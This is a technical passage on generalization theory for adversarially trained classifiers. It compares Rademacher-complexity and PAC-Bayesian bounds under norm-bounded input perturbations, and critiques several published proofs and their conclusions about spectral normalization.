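Give each of the $n$ training inputs a random sign $\sigma_i$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The Rademacher complexity of a class $\mathcal G$ of functions is the highest correlation with these signs that any function in the class reaches, averaged over all draws of the signs:

$$\mathfrak R(\mathcal G)=\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{g\in\mathcal G}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,g(x_i,y_i)\Big].$$

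The signs have nothing to do with the inputs, so a class that correlates well with them can fit noise. In the adversarial version, each network $f$ contributes its worst-case loss, $\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(f(x+\delta),y)$. Call the class of these losses $\tilde{\mathcal H}$. Its complexity $\mathfrak R(\tilde{\mathcal H})$ is the adversarial Rademacher complexity. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\eta$ over the draw of the sample, every network in the class satisfies

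$$\text{robust test loss}\ \le\ \text{robust training loss}+2\,\mathfrak R(\tilde{\mathcal H})+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\eta)}{2n}} .$$

Yin and colleagues obtain this directly from the classical theorem, because the worst-case loss is also a bounded function of an input and its label. With 50,000 samples and $\eta=0.01$, the last term is about 0.02, so the guarantee depends almost entirely on the complexity. If the class is so rich that, for any draw of the signs, some network has loss 1 on the inputs with positive signs and loss 0 on the others, then the complexity is about one half. Twice that is 1, so the bound is vacuous.

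The ramp loss turns this bound on losses into a bound on error rates. For two classes, $y=\pm1$, and a network with a single score $f(x)$, the margin is $y f(x)$. The ramp loss is 1 when the margin is negative and falls linearly to 0 at margin $\gamma$. With this loss, the left side of the inequality is at least the robust test error, and the robust training loss is at most the share of training inputs whose robust margin is below $\gamma$. Since the ramp's slope has magnitude $1/\gamma$, a standard inequality gives $\mathfrak R(\tilde{\mathcal H})\le\mathfrak R(\tilde{\mathcal F})/\gamma$, where $\tilde{\mathcal F}$ is the class of robust margins. It remains to compute $\mathfrak R(\tilde{\mathcal F})$ and compare it with $\mathfrak R(\mathcal F)$, the complexity of the ordinary margins.

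Up to constants, the worst network in a class also has a generalization gap as large as the Rademacher complexity of the class's losses. Training may find a network with a much smaller gap, so a large complexity does not prove that a trained network generalizes badly.

### Linear classifiers under attack

In the Gaussian model, the worst $\ell_\infty$ attack lowered a linear score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. The same holds for any linear classifier $f(x)=w^\top x$, so its robust margin is

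$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} y\,w^\top(x+\delta)\;=\;y\,w^\top x-\varepsilon\|w\|_1 ,$$

where $\|w\|_1$, the $\ell_1$ norm, is that sum. Two weight vectors of the same Euclidean length can lose very different amounts. Take $D=3072$, $\varepsilon=8/255$ and length 1. A classifier that puts all its weight on one pixel value loses 0.03. A classifier that spreads its weight evenly has entries of size $1/\sqrt{3072}\approx0.018$ and an $\ell_1$ norm of 55.4, and it loses 1.74, which is $\varepsilon\sqrt D$.

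Now let the class contain every $w$ with $\|w\|_2\le M$. Its adversarial complexity is the average, over the random signs, of the largest value of

$$\frac1n\Big[\sum_i\sigma_i\,y_i\,w^\top x_i\;-\;\varepsilon\|w\|_1\sum_i\sigma_i\Big].$$

The first sum gives the ordinary complexity, which is at most $MB/\sqrt n$. The second term comes from the attack and is the same for every input, so its contribution is proportional to the sum of the $n$ random signs, which is typically about $\sqrt n$ in size. Since $\|w\|_1$ can reach $M\sqrt D$, the attack adds at most $\varepsilon M\sqrt{D/n}$.

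No better proof can remove the factor $\sqrt D$. In about half of the draws the sum of the signs is negative, so the second term is positive. The class can then exploit it fully by choosing weights of equal size whose signs also make the first sum positive. In the other draws, zero weights avoid any loss. On average, the complexity is therefore at least a constant fraction of $\varepsilon M\sqrt{D/n}$. Pairing each draw with its opposite shows that the complexity never falls below its ordinary value either. Together these steps give the theorem of Yin and colleagues, for some constant $c$ between 0 and 1:

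$$\max\Big\{\mathfrak R(\mathcal F),\ c\,\varepsilon M\sqrt{\tfrac Dn}\Big\}\ \le\ \mathfrak R(\tilde{\mathcal F})\ \le\ \mathfrak R(\mathcal F)+\varepsilon M\sqrt{\tfrac Dn}.$$

If the class limits the $\ell_p$ norm of the weights instead, $\sqrt D$ becomes $D^{1-1/p}$. This factor equals 1 for $p=1$ and grows with $D$ for every larger $p$, so the term that an $\ell_\infty$ attack adds is independent of the dimension only under an $\ell_1$ limit.

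Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, extended the result to attacks measured in any $\ell_r$ norm. The dimension factor becomes $\max(D^{1-1/r-1/p},1)$, which equals 1 whenever $1/r+1/p\ge1$. This includes an $\ell_2$ attack with an $\ell_2$ limit on the weights, where the exponent is exactly zero. The attack adds at most $\varepsilon M/(2\sqrt n)$ times the dimension factor to the Rademacher complexity, and the complexity under attack is at least $\varepsilon M/(2\sqrt{2n})$ times the same factor.

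Khim and Loh (2018), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, had found nearly the same upper bound at the same time as Yin and colleagues, and drew almost the opposite conclusion from it. They limit the two norms separately, $\|w\|_2\le M$ and $\|w\|_1\le M_1$, and for an $\ell_\infty$ attack they get

$$\mathfrak R(\tilde{\mathcal F})\le\frac{MB}{\sqrt n}+\frac{\varepsilon M_1}{2\sqrt n}.$$

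The dimension does not appear explicitly in Khim and Loh's bound, and they conclude that adversarial perturbations have a somewhat limited effect on generalization. Yin and colleagues, by contrast, read their own theorem as evidence that robust generalization can be hard. Khim and Loh's bound can still depend on the dimension through $M_1$, which can lie anywhere between $M$ and $M\sqrt D$, where $M\sqrt D$ is about $55M$ for CIFAR-10. How much the attack increases the bound depends on whether good classifiers for the data concentrate their weight on a few inputs.

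### How much the dimension costs on images

For photographs, the factor $\sqrt D$ matters less than it seems to, because the ordinary complexity is proportional to the length of the inputs, which also grows as $\sqrt D$ when an image gains pixels of the same brightness. If a typical pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image is 0.5, the image has length $0.5\sqrt{3072}\approx27.7$. An attack of size 8/255 adds 1.74, or about 6%, and this percentage would be the same at any resolution. The dimension factor separates robust from ordinary learning only if the inputs keep a fixed length while $D$ grows.

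The attack can increase the bound much more by shrinking the margin. Suppose a weight vector of length 1 with evenly spread entries gives an input an ordinary margin of 2. Under attack the margin falls to 0.26, so the factor $1/\gamma$ in the bound becomes almost eight times larger.

Yin and colleagues tested the role of dimension on MNIST with linear classifiers, each trained on 1,000 random digits. They shrank the images from 784 pixels to 196 by merging each block of four pixels into one, and enlarged them to 3,136 by replacing each pixel with a block of four at half its value. Both changes preserve the Euclidean norm of every image. The robust generalization gap grew with the dimension, as the theorem predicts. But every pixel in the larger images is half as bright, so an attack with the same $\varepsilon$ is twice as strong relative to the image. Real photographs do not lose brightness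 at higher resolution, so the experiment confirms the formula but does not show that high resolution itself makes robust learning harder.

In their other experiments they added a penalty $\lambda\|W\|_1$, the sum of the absolute weights, to the adversarial training loss. For linear classifiers, again with 1,000 digits and ten runs per setting, a larger $\lambda$ gave a smaller gap. The same happened when they trained a four-layer ReLU network, with two convolutional layers, on all of MNIST against PGD. They plot only the gap, which may have shrunk because the penalty worsened the fit to the training data. The gap on MNIST is also small even without the penalty.

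### Why the proofs stall at the second layer

For ordinary training, one standard proof removes one layer at a time. If $M_i$ bounds the Frobenius norm of layer $i$, the complexity of $L$-layer ReLU networks is at most $2M_L$ times that of the networks without the last layer. Repeating this down to the first layer gives the bound $B\,2^L\prod_i M_i/\sqrt n$, and later work reduced $2^L$ to $\sqrt L$. Each step requires evaluating the shorter and longer networks on the same inputs.

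Under attack, the inputs depend on the network's weights. Take a tiny network $f(x)=w_2\max(w_1x,0)$ and an input of class $+1$. If $w_2$ is positive, the attacker lowers the hidden unit, and if $w_2$ is negative, the attacker raises it. When the proof removes the last layer, it therefore loses information needed to determine which perturbed input the first layer receives. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, identify this dependence of the input on all the weights as the main obstacle. It also blocks the other standard proof, used by Bartlett and colleagues, which counts how many distinct outputs each layer can produce, to within a small error, when its inputs are fixed.

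Several papers avoided the obstacle by replacing the worst-case loss with a surrogate, a different loss that is easier to analyse. Khim and Loh let the attacker choose a separate perturbation for each path through the network from input to output. An attacker with this freedom does at least as much harm as a real one, so the surrogate is an upper bound on the true loss. For an $\ell_\infty$ attack on a network with $L$ layers, the complexity of the surrogate is at most of order

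$$\sqrt{\frac Ln}\;\Big(B\,\|W_1\|_F+\varepsilon\,\|W_1\|_{1,\infty}\Big)\prod_{i=2}^{L}\|W_i\|_{1,\infty},$$

where $\|W\|_{1,\infty}$ is the largest $\ell_1$ norm of any row of $W$. Yin and colleagues used a semidefinite relaxation, an efficiently computable upper bound on the attack's effect, for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The attack adds a term $2\varepsilon b_1b_2/(\gamma\sqrt n)$ to their bound, where $b_1$ limits the sum of all absolute weights in the first layer and $b_2$ the sum of the lengths of the rows in the second. As in the linear case, a limit on the $\ell_1$ norm keeps the dimension out.

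These theorems bound robust test error by the surrogate loss on the training set plus a penalty. But adversarial training lowers the loss that PGD finds, and the surrogate can stay high while that loss falls to zero. The theorems therefore do not bound the robust generalization gap, the difference between robust test error and robust training error. Xiao and colleagues raise the same objection to a 2021 analysis by Gao and Wang, which uses the loss under a single FGSM step. That analysis also assumes that the gradient of the loss never falls below a fixed size $\kappa$, and its bound grows without limit as $\kappa$ approaches zero.

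Awasthi and colleagues worked with the true worst-case loss, but only for networks with one hidden layer. For $h$ hidden units, their bound is of order

$$\frac{(B+\varepsilon)\sqrt{hD\,\ln n}\;M_1M_2}{\sqrt n}.$$

It contains the square root of $hD$, the number of weights in the first layer, a dependence that norm-based bounds were meant to avoid.

### The bound for deep networks

Xiao and colleagues bound the true worst-case loss at any depth. For networks of width at most $h$ (counting the input layer) whose layers have Frobenius norms at most $M_i$, and for attacks in an $\ell_p$ norm with $p\le2$, the result is

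$$\mathfrak R(\tilde{\mathcal H})\ \le\ \mathcal O\!\left(\frac{(B+\varepsilon)\,h\sqrt{L\ln L}\ \prod_{i=1}^{L}M_i}{\sqrt n}\right)$$

for a loss with slope at most 1. With the ramp loss the bound gains the factor $1/\gamma$. For one hidden layer it improves on the result of Awasthi and colleagues by the factor $\sqrt{\ln n}$, which is about 3.3 for CIFAR-10.

The first of the two devices in the proof deals with the fact that the worst-case input differs between networks. Take two networks with losses $g_1$ and $g_2$, and suppose the first has the larger worst-case loss, reached at the perturbed input $x'$. The second network's worst-case loss is at least $g_2(x')$, so the two worst-case losses differ by at most $g_1(x')-g_2(x')$. This bound compares both networks at a single input, which Xiao and colleagues call an intermediate adversarial example, and it requires no formula for the worst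 perturbation. For example, let $x=1$, $y=+1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, and compare the one-weight classifiers $w=1$ and $w=-1$. The attacker moves the input to 0.9 against the first and to 1.1 against the second, which gives robust margins of 0.9 and $-1.1$, a difference of 2.0. At the common input 1.1, where the second classifier does worst, the margins are 1.1 and $-1.1$, and their difference of 2.2 is an upper bound on 2.0.

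The intermediate example still changes with the pair of networks, so a count of layer outputs on fixed inputs remains impossible. The second device, layer-wise induction, counts weight matrices instead:

1. For each layer, choose a finite set of matrices such that every allowed $W_i$ lies within a distance $\delta_i$ of one of them.
2. Given a trained network, replace its matrices by their nearest neighbours one layer at a time, always evaluating at the same intermediate example.
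3. Each replacement changes the output by at most $(B+\varepsilon)\,\delta_i\prod_{k\ne i}M_k$, and the total change is at most the sum over layers.

The number of networks that this produces is the product of the sizes of the finite sets. A set that covers all matrices with $m$ entries needs up to $(3M_i/\delta_i)^m$ members. A standard integral then converts the logarithm of that number into a bound on Rademacher complexity. Because $m$ stands in the exponent, the total number of weights $P$ enters the result. For the ramp loss, the full statement is

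$$\mathfrak R(\tilde{\mathcal H})\ \le\ \frac{24}{\gamma}\,(B+\varepsilon)\,\sqrt{\frac{P\,\ln(3L)}{n}}\ \prod_{i=1}^{L}M_i ,$$

and the headline form follows from $P\le Lh^2$.

The bound is far too large to certify anything. No margin can exceed $B\prod_iM_i$, the highest score such a network can give, so the complexity bound is at least $24\sqrt{P\ln(3L)/n}$, whatever the norms are. For a ten-layer network with 10 million weights and the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, this is about 626, and any value above one half is vacuous. Bringing it below one half would take nearly 80 billion images. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that norm-based bounds are excessively large in practice, with values above $10^9$ for the networks they trained.

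They also prove a lower bound of order $(B+\varepsilon)\prod_iM_i/\sqrt n$, using a particular data set and a network with linear activations, so the complexity of the class does grow with the product of norms. The factor $h\sqrt{L\ln L}$ in their upper bound, about 2,500 for ten layers of width 512, may only reflect the method of proof. That weakens one of their explanations for the robust gap. They compare their bound with the best ordinary one, which has the factor $B\sqrt L$ where theirs has $(B+\varepsilon)h\sqrt{L\ln L}$, and they treat the larger factor as unavoidable in the adversarial setting. But a comparison of two upper bounds is weak evidence about the quantities they bound. For linear classifiers, where the upper and lower bounds match, the same comparison gives a difference of only a few percent on images. The product of norms divided by the margin is the better candidate explanation,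 and their measurements of it on trained networks belong with the other evidence on weight norms.

Xiao and colleagues describe their result, which first appeared in 2022, as the first of its kind for deep networks. Mustafa, Lei and Kloft had also derived bounds on the adversarial risk of deep networks in *On the Generalization Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2022), by replacing the continuous set of perturbations with a fine grid. The training inputs shifted by every grid point form a much larger sample, but it no longer depends on the weights, so the ordinary covering arguments apply to it. Xiao and colleagues count weight matrices instead of perturbations.

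### What ℓ∞ attacks mean for a spectral cap

The deep bound uses Frobenius norms, which can be far larger than the spectral norms that spectral normalization caps. A $512\times512$ layer with all singular values equal to 1 has a spectral norm of 1 and a Frobenius norm of 22.6. For ten such layers, the product of the spectral norms is 1 and the product of the Frobenius norms is about $3.5\times10^{13}$.

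This mismatch is harmless because the proof uses only two properties of the norm. The norm must limit how much a layer stretches a vector, and a ball of matrices in that norm must have a cover of size $(3M_i/\delta_i)^m$. The spectral norm has both properties, so the same argument gives the same bound with spectral norms in the product. But a cap lowers the highest possible margin by the same factor as it lowers the product, so the best possible value of the bound stays at 626 in the example.

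The mismatch between the spectral norm and the $\ell_\infty$ attack is harder to repair. Yin and colleagues show that for the class of all ReLU networks whose product of spectral norms is at most $r$, the complexity of the robust margins is at least

$$c\,r\left(\frac{\|X\|_F}{n}+\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac Dn}\right),$$

where $X$ is the matrix of all training inputs and $\|X\|_F/n$ is their root-mean-square length divided by $\sqrt n$. The proof finds linear classifiers inside the class. Two ReLU units can compute any linear function, since $t=\max(t,0)-\max(-t,0)$. The first layer then holds the rows $w$ and $-w$, the last layer subtracts one unit from the other, and the layers between pass both values on. The product of spectral norms is $2\|w\|_2$, so the class contains every linear classifier with $\|w\|_2\le r/2$ and inherits the factor $\sqrt D$ from them. These networks use at most two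 directions per layer, so their spectral complexity $\Phi$ is at most $2Lr^2$. Limiting $\Phi$ as well as the spectral norms would not exclude them.

Xiao and colleagues' bound for deep networks has the same factor. For an $\ell_\infty$ attack, $B+\varepsilon$ becomes $\sqrt D\,(B_\infty+\varepsilon)$, where $B_\infty$ is the largest pixel value. They also prove a version that replaces the Frobenius norm with $\|W_i\|_{1,\infty}$, the largest $\ell_1$ norm of a row, and has no factor $\sqrt D$ for any $\ell_p$ attack.

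A spectral cap controls these row norms only loosely. A fully connected first layer with spectral norm 1 can have a row with an $\ell_1$ norm of 55.4, since the row can have weights on all 3,072 inputs. Convolution helps because a unit with a $3\times3$ filter on three colour channels has only 27 inputs, so its $\ell_1$ norm is at most $\sqrt{27}\approx5.2$ times the spectral norm. Deeper layers have many more channels, however, and the product over all layers can still become very large.

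For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the theory therefore favours penalizing $\ell_1$ norms over capping spectral norms, though the MNIST experiments of Yin and colleagues are weak evidence that such a penalty would help on harder data. For $\ell_2$ attacks, the spectral norm is the relevant quantity, and neither the linear theorem nor the deep bound contains the dimension factor. Trying spectral normalization under $\ell_2$ attacks therefore tests the theory more fairly, even though most published robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 are for $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

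## Bounds from PAC-Bayesian analysis and spectral norms

The Rademacher bound for deep networks grows with the number of weights, whatever their trained values. A PAC-Bayesian bound instead depends on how much random noise the trained weights can tolerate. If the predictions barely change under strong noise, the weights need only rough values, which leave little room for memorizing the training sample. Neyshabur and colleagues obtained the non-adversarial spectral bound this way. Their short proof shows exactly which step fails under adversarial attack.

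### Noise in the weights

Fix a distribution $P$ over weights before seeing any data. After training, add random noise $u$ to the learned weights $w$. A theorem that McAllester proved in 1999 limits the average error of the noisy network. With probability at least $1-\eta$ over the draw of $n$ samples,

$$\mathbb E_u[L_0(f_{w+u})]\ \le\ \mathbb E_u[\hat L_0(f_{w+u})]+2\sqrt{\frac{2\big(\mathrm{KL}(w+u\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac{2n}{\eta}\big)}{n-1}} .$$

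The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the distribution of the noisy weights is from $P$. If $P$ is a Gaussian centred on zero with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every weight, and the noise has the same $\sigma$, the divergence is $|w|^2/(2\sigma^2)$, where $|w|^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. Doubling $\sigma$ cuts the divergence to a quarter, so the best choice is the largest $\sigma$ that the network can tolerate.

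This theorem covers the noisy network, and the margin connects it to the network without noise. Suppose that, with probability at least one half, the noise moves every class score by less than $\gamma/4$ on every input of length at most $B$. The difference between two scores then moves by less than $\gamma/2$. If the trained network misclassifies an input, the margin of that input in the noisy network is below $\gamma/2$. If a training input has a margin below $\gamma/2$ in the noisy network, its margin in the trained network is below $\gamma$. The proof keeps only the noise that satisfies the condition, which at most doubles the divergence and adds 2, and the result is

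$$L_0(f_w)\ \le\ \hat L_\gamma(f_w)+4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(w+u\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac{6n}{\eta}}{n-1}} .$$

### From the noise to the spectral complexity

How strong can the noise be? Write $U_i$ for the noise in layer $i$ and $\Delta_i$ for the length of the change in that layer's output. For an input of length at most $B$,

$$\Delta_{i+1}\ \le\ \big(\|W_{i+1}\|_2+\|U_{i+1}\|_2\big)\,\Delta_i\;+\;\|U_{i+1}\|_2\;B\prod_{j\le i}\|W_j\|_2 .$$

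The first term is the change from earlier layers, which the noisy layer stretches further. The second comes from the layer's own noise acting on the signal that would have arrived without any noise. If no $\|U_i\|_2$ exceeds $\|W_i\|_2/L$, working through all $L$ layers gives

$$\|f_{w+u}(x)-f_w(x)\|_2\ \le\ e\,B\prod_{i=1}^L\|W_i\|_2\ \sum_{i=1}^L\frac{\|U_i\|_2}{\|W_i\|_2} .$$

The constant $e$ appears because $(1+1/L)^L$ never exceeds it. For three layers of spectral norm 2, noise of spectral norm 0.01 in each, and an input of length 1, the formula bounds the change in output by 0.33. Bounding the change one layer at a time gives 0.12, so the closed formula is already looser by almost a factor of three.

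Random noise has a predictable spectral norm. With probability at least one half, every layer of width $h$ has $\|U_i\|_2\le\sigma\sqrt{2h\ln(4Lh)}$. If all layers have the same spectral norm $\beta$, the output therefore moves by less than $\gamma/4$ when

$$\sigma=\frac{\gamma}{42\,L\,B\,\beta^{L-1}\sqrt{h\ln(4Lh)}} .$$

Inserting this into $|w|^2/(2\sigma^2)$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}\ \le\ \frac{882\,B^2L^2h\ln(4Lh)}{\gamma^2}\ \cdot\ \beta^{2L-2}\sum_{i=1}^L\|W_i\|_F^2 ,$$

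and the last part, $\beta^{2L-2}\sum_i\|W_i\|_F^2$, is the spectral complexity $\Phi$. The Frobenius norms enter because they measure how far the weights have moved from zero, where $P$ has its centre.

Assuming equal spectral norms loses no generality for ReLU networks, because moving scale from one layer to another changes neither the function nor $\Phi$. However, $\sigma$ depends on $\beta$, which training determines, while the prior $P$ must be chosen before seeing the data. The proof therefore repeats the argument for every $\beta$ on a grid fixed in advance. About $L\,n^{1/(2L)}$ grid values are enough, which is 17 for ten layers and 50,000 samples, and covering all of them adds only a logarithmic term to the bound.

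The proof permits only very small noise. In a network with ten layers of width 512 and all singular values equal to 1, a typical weight has size 0.044. Even with the largest margin such a network can have, $\sqrt2\,B$, the formula gives $\sigma\approx0.00005$, about a thousandth of that size. The divergence is then about $10^{12}$, but with 50,000 samples it must be below about 3,000 for the penalty to stay below 1.

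Neyshabur and colleagues compare their result with a bound based on the number of parameters. In the most favourable case, where $B\prod_i\|W_i\|_2/\gamma$ is about 1, the spectral bound is smaller only if $\|W_i\|_F^2/\|W_i\|_2^2$ is well below $h/L$. In a ten-layer network of width 512, this ratio would have to be well below 51, out of a maximum of 512. Rescaling a layer's whole weight matrix to lower its spectral norm does not change the ratio.

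Part of the slack comes from the noise model. In *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out that the standard proof adds equally strong noise to every weight, although trained networks are much more sensitive in some directions than in others. They think the estimate of the noise's spectral norm may also loosen the bound, especially in deep networks. They instead let the noise differ between directions and solve for the distribution with the smallest divergence, using a matrix that describes how strongly each change in the weights affects the output. The resulting bounds for fully connected, residual and convolutional networks are comparable to the earlier ones or tighter.

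### Why an attack breaks the argument

Under attack, adding noise to the weights also changes the perturbation. The proof now needs a limit on

$$\big\|f_{w+u}\big(x+\delta_{w+u}(x)\big)-f_w\big(x+\delta_w(x)\big)\big\|_2 ,$$

where $\delta_w(x)$ is the perturbation that the attack finds against weights $w$. This change has two parts. One is the effect of the noise at a single perturbed input, and the lemma for clean inputs handles it with $B+\varepsilon$ in place of $B$. The other is the effect of moving from $\delta_w(x)$ to $\delta_{w+u}(x)$, which can be as large as $\prod_i\|W_i\|_2$ times the distance between them. That distance can reach $2\varepsilon$ however weak the noise is.

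For example, suppose an image of a cat gets a score of 1 for "cat", and the attacker can raise either the "dog" score or the "fox" score from 0 to 0.9, but not both. The two attacks are equally harmful, so a tiny change in the weights can switch the attacker from one to the other. The dog and fox scores then each change by 0.9, however small the weight noise.

### Bounds for FGM, PGM and Wasserstein attacks

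Farnia and colleagues addressed this in 2018 by assuming conditions under which the attack itself changes slowly with the weights. The activation function must be zero at zero, with a slope that is at most 1 and changes at a rate of at most 1. The functions tanh and ELU (a smoothed variant of ReLU) meet these conditions, but ReLU does not because its slope jumps at zero. The training loss must be equally smooth. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input must have length at least $\kappa>0$ for every label and at every point within $\varepsilon$ of any possible input.

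The last assumption is there because an $\ell_2$ FGM perturbation is the gradient rescaled to length $\varepsilon$. For two gradients $z_1$ and $z_2$, the longer of which has length at least $\kappa$,

$$\Big\|\varepsilon\frac{z_1}{\|z_1\|}-\varepsilon\frac{z_2}{\|z_2\|}\Big\|\ \le\ \frac{2\varepsilon}{\kappa}\,\|z_1-z_2\| .$$

A change of 0.02 barely alters the direction of a gradient of length 1, but it can reverse a gradient of length 0.01. Under the smoothness assumptions, small noise changes the gradient only slightly, so the perturbation also changes little.

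The resulting bound for FGM has the same form as the ordinary one. The factor $B$ becomes $B+\varepsilon$, and in place of $\Phi$ stands

$$\Phi^{\text{FGM}}=\Big\{\prod_{i=1}^L\|W_i\|_2\,\Big(1+\frac{\varepsilon}{\kappa}\,G\Big)\Big\}^2\ \sum_{i=1}^L\frac{\|W_i\|_F^2}{\|W_i\|_2^2},\qquad G=\prod_{i=1}^L\|W_i\|_2\ \sum_{i=1}^L\prod_{j=1}^i\|W_j\|_2 .$$

$G$ is an upper bound on how fast the input gradient can change with the input. Compared with $\Phi$, the attack contributes the factor $(1+\varepsilon G/\kappa)^2$. The 2023 PAC-Bayesian paper by Xiao and colleagues gives this factor without the square. Smooth activations do not allow moving scale between layers, so the theorem also requires every layer's spectral norm to lie within a factor $M$ of the geometric mean of these norms. This requirement affects only a logarithmic term.

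For PGM with $r$ steps of size $\alpha$, the factor on $\Phi$ becomes

$$\Big(1+\frac{\alpha}{\kappa}\,\frac{1-q^r}{1-q}\,G\Big)^2,\qquad q=\frac{2\alpha G}{\kappa} .$$

This formula seems to give too small a factor for PGM. With $G=3$ and $\varepsilon/\kappa=0.5$, the FGM factor is 6.25. For the PGM settings in Farnia and colleagues' experiments, 15 steps of size $2\varepsilon/15$, the formula gives 1.78, even though the iterated attack has more ways to amplify a small change in the weights. Each PGM step starts from the previous perturbation, so a difference between two perturbations carries over to the next step. The induction in the printed proof drops this difference and includes only the change in the new step's direction. Restoring the dropped difference turns the fraction into $((1+q)^r-1)/q$, which is about 386 in this example instead of 1.67, and raises the factor to roughly 6,000.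 The PGM bound should therefore be much weaker than published, but the FGM bound doesn't depend on this part of the proof.

The third theorem covers Wasserstein risk minimization (WRM), which replaces the fixed limit on perturbation size with a penalty, so the attacker maximizes the loss minus $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\delta\|^2$. If $\lambda$ exceeds $G$, this problem has a single solution that changes smoothly with the weights, so the proof does not need $\kappa$. The factor on $\Phi$ simplifies to $(\lambda/(\lambda-G))^2$, and $B$ becomes $B+\prod_i\|W_i\|_2/\lambda$, where the added term bounds the length of a WRM perturbation. The condition $\lambda>G$ also keeps perturbations shorter than 0.33 for three layers of spectral norm 1, and shorter than 0.07 for three layers of spectral norm 2. A spectral cap therefore widens the range of WRM attacks that the theorem covers.

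### Three layers of equal spectral norm

The dependence on the spectral norm is easiest to see in a network with three layers, each of spectral norm $\beta$, where $G=\beta^3(\beta+\beta^2+\beta^3)$. In the third column of the table, $\varepsilon/\kappa$ is fixed at 0.5 for all three networks.

| $\beta$ | $G$ | Factor on $\Phi$ if $\varepsilon/\kappa=0.5$ | Largest possible $\kappa$ | Factor on $\Phi$ if $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\kappa$ is as large as possible |
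|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 0.125 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 3 | 6.25 | 1 | 6.25 |
| 2 | 112 | 3,249 | 8 | 64 |

The third column, where $\varepsilon/\kappa=0.5$, can overstate the benefit of spectral normalization, because lowering the spectral norm $\beta$ also lowers the largest possible $\kappa$. In that column, halving $\beta$ from 2 to 1 lowers the attack's factor about 500 times, and halving it again nearly removes the factor. But the loss has slope at most 1 in the scores, and backpropagation through each layer stretches the gradient at most $\beta$ times, so $\kappa$ cannot exceed $\beta^3$. The first row therefore describes an attack of size at most 0.0625, while the last row allows one of size 4.

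The last column shows the factor for the three networks under the same attack, with $\kappa$ set to the largest value each could have. The factor now varies 31-fold between $\beta=0.5$ and $\beta=2$ instead of almost 3,000-fold. Over the same range, the ordinary part of $\Phi$, the product of squared spectral norms, grows 4,096-fold. Most of the improvement that a cap brings to this bound would therefore occur even without an attack.

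Farnia and colleagues conclude from their theorems that the adversarial part of the bound vanishes when the spectral norms are small enough. This conclusion holds if $\kappa$ shrinks no faster than the product of spectral norms, but successful training pushes $\kappa$ lower. For the cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the scores has length at most $\sqrt2\,(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. At an input where $p = 0.999$, the gradient is therefore at most 0.0014 times the product of spectral norms. The factor on $\Phi$ then exceeds a million for the middle row of the table.

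To check the assumption, they trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with spectral normalization and plotted the lengths of the loss gradients at the training images. They inferred from the distribution that a positive minimum exists for spectrally normalized networks. This is weak support, because the theorem requires a positive minimum over every point within $\varepsilon$ of every possible image, and for every label. A single peak or valley of the loss anywhere in that region makes $\kappa$ zero and the bound infinite.

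### The robust margin is as stable as the margin

Xiao and colleagues removed these assumptions by tracking the margin instead of the scores. In the cat example, the dog and fox scores jump by 0.9 when the attack switches targets, but the margin is 0.1 before and after. They show that, in general, such a switch does not make the margin jump.

Pick two classes and write $m_w(x)$ for the difference between their scores at input $x$. Let $\tilde m_w(x)$ be the smallest value of $m_w(x')$ over all $x'$ within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. Suppose that replacing $w$ by $w'$ changes the difference at every input by at most a constant times the length of the input,

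$$|m_w(x)-m_{w'}(x)|\ \le\ c\,\|x\| \quad\text{for all }x .$$

Then the robust version satisfies $|\tilde m_w(x)-\tilde m_{w'}(x)|\le c\,(\|x\|+\varepsilon)$.

To prove it, assume that $\tilde m_w(x)$ is the larger of the two robust values; otherwise swap the names. Let $x'$ be the input at which $m_{w'}$ takes its smallest value within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, so that $\tilde m_{w'}(x)=m_{w'}(x')$. Since $x'$ is also available to an attacker of $w$, the minimum $\tilde m_w(x)$ is at most $m_w(x')$. Subtracting gives

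$$0\ \le\ \tilde m_w(x)-\tilde m_{w'}(x)\ \le\ m_w(x')-m_{w'}(x')\ \le\ c\,\|x'\|\ \le\ c\,(\|x\|+\varepsilon) .$$

Both networks now receive the same input $x'$, so the distance between their own worst perturbations no longer matters. The Rademacher bound for deep networks uses the same technique with its intermediate adversarial example.

The rest is the standard proof with small changes. The difference between two scores moves at most twice as far as the output vector, so for noise $U_i$ the constant is

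$$c=2e\prod_{i=1}^L\|W_i\|_2\ \sum_{i=1}^L\frac{\|U_i\|_2}{\|W_i\|_2} .$$

The margin argument works equally well if the noise moves every robust difference between two classes by less than $\gamma/2$, and the condition on individual scores becomes unnecessary. Let $R_0(f)$ be the probability that some allowed perturbation makes the network misclassify a new input, and $\hat R_\gamma(f)$ the share of training inputs with a robust margin of $\gamma$ or less. With probability at least $1-\eta$, every ReLU network with $L$ layers of width at most $h$ satisfies, for $\ell_2$ attacks,

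$$R_0(f)\ \le\ \hat R_\gamma(f)+\mathcal O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{(B+\varepsilon)^2L^2h\ln(Lh)\,\Phi(f)+\ln(Ln/\eta)}{\gamma^2\,n}}\right).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the ordinary spectral complexity, and neither $\kappa$ nor any smoothness condition appears.

The theorem concerns the worst perturbation, so its guarantee is stronger than one for a particular attack and also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. It is harder to apply, because PGD can miss the worst perturbation and therefore gives only a lower bound on $\hat R_\gamma$.

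For the same reason, the theorem doesn't fully replace Farnia and colleagues' theorem. A network trained only against FGM can have a low training error under FGM and a high $\hat R_\gamma$, as presumably happened with the networks in Mądry and colleagues' experiments that weren't robust to PGD. The newer bound is then uninformative, but the older one still limits the gap under FGM if its assumptions hold.

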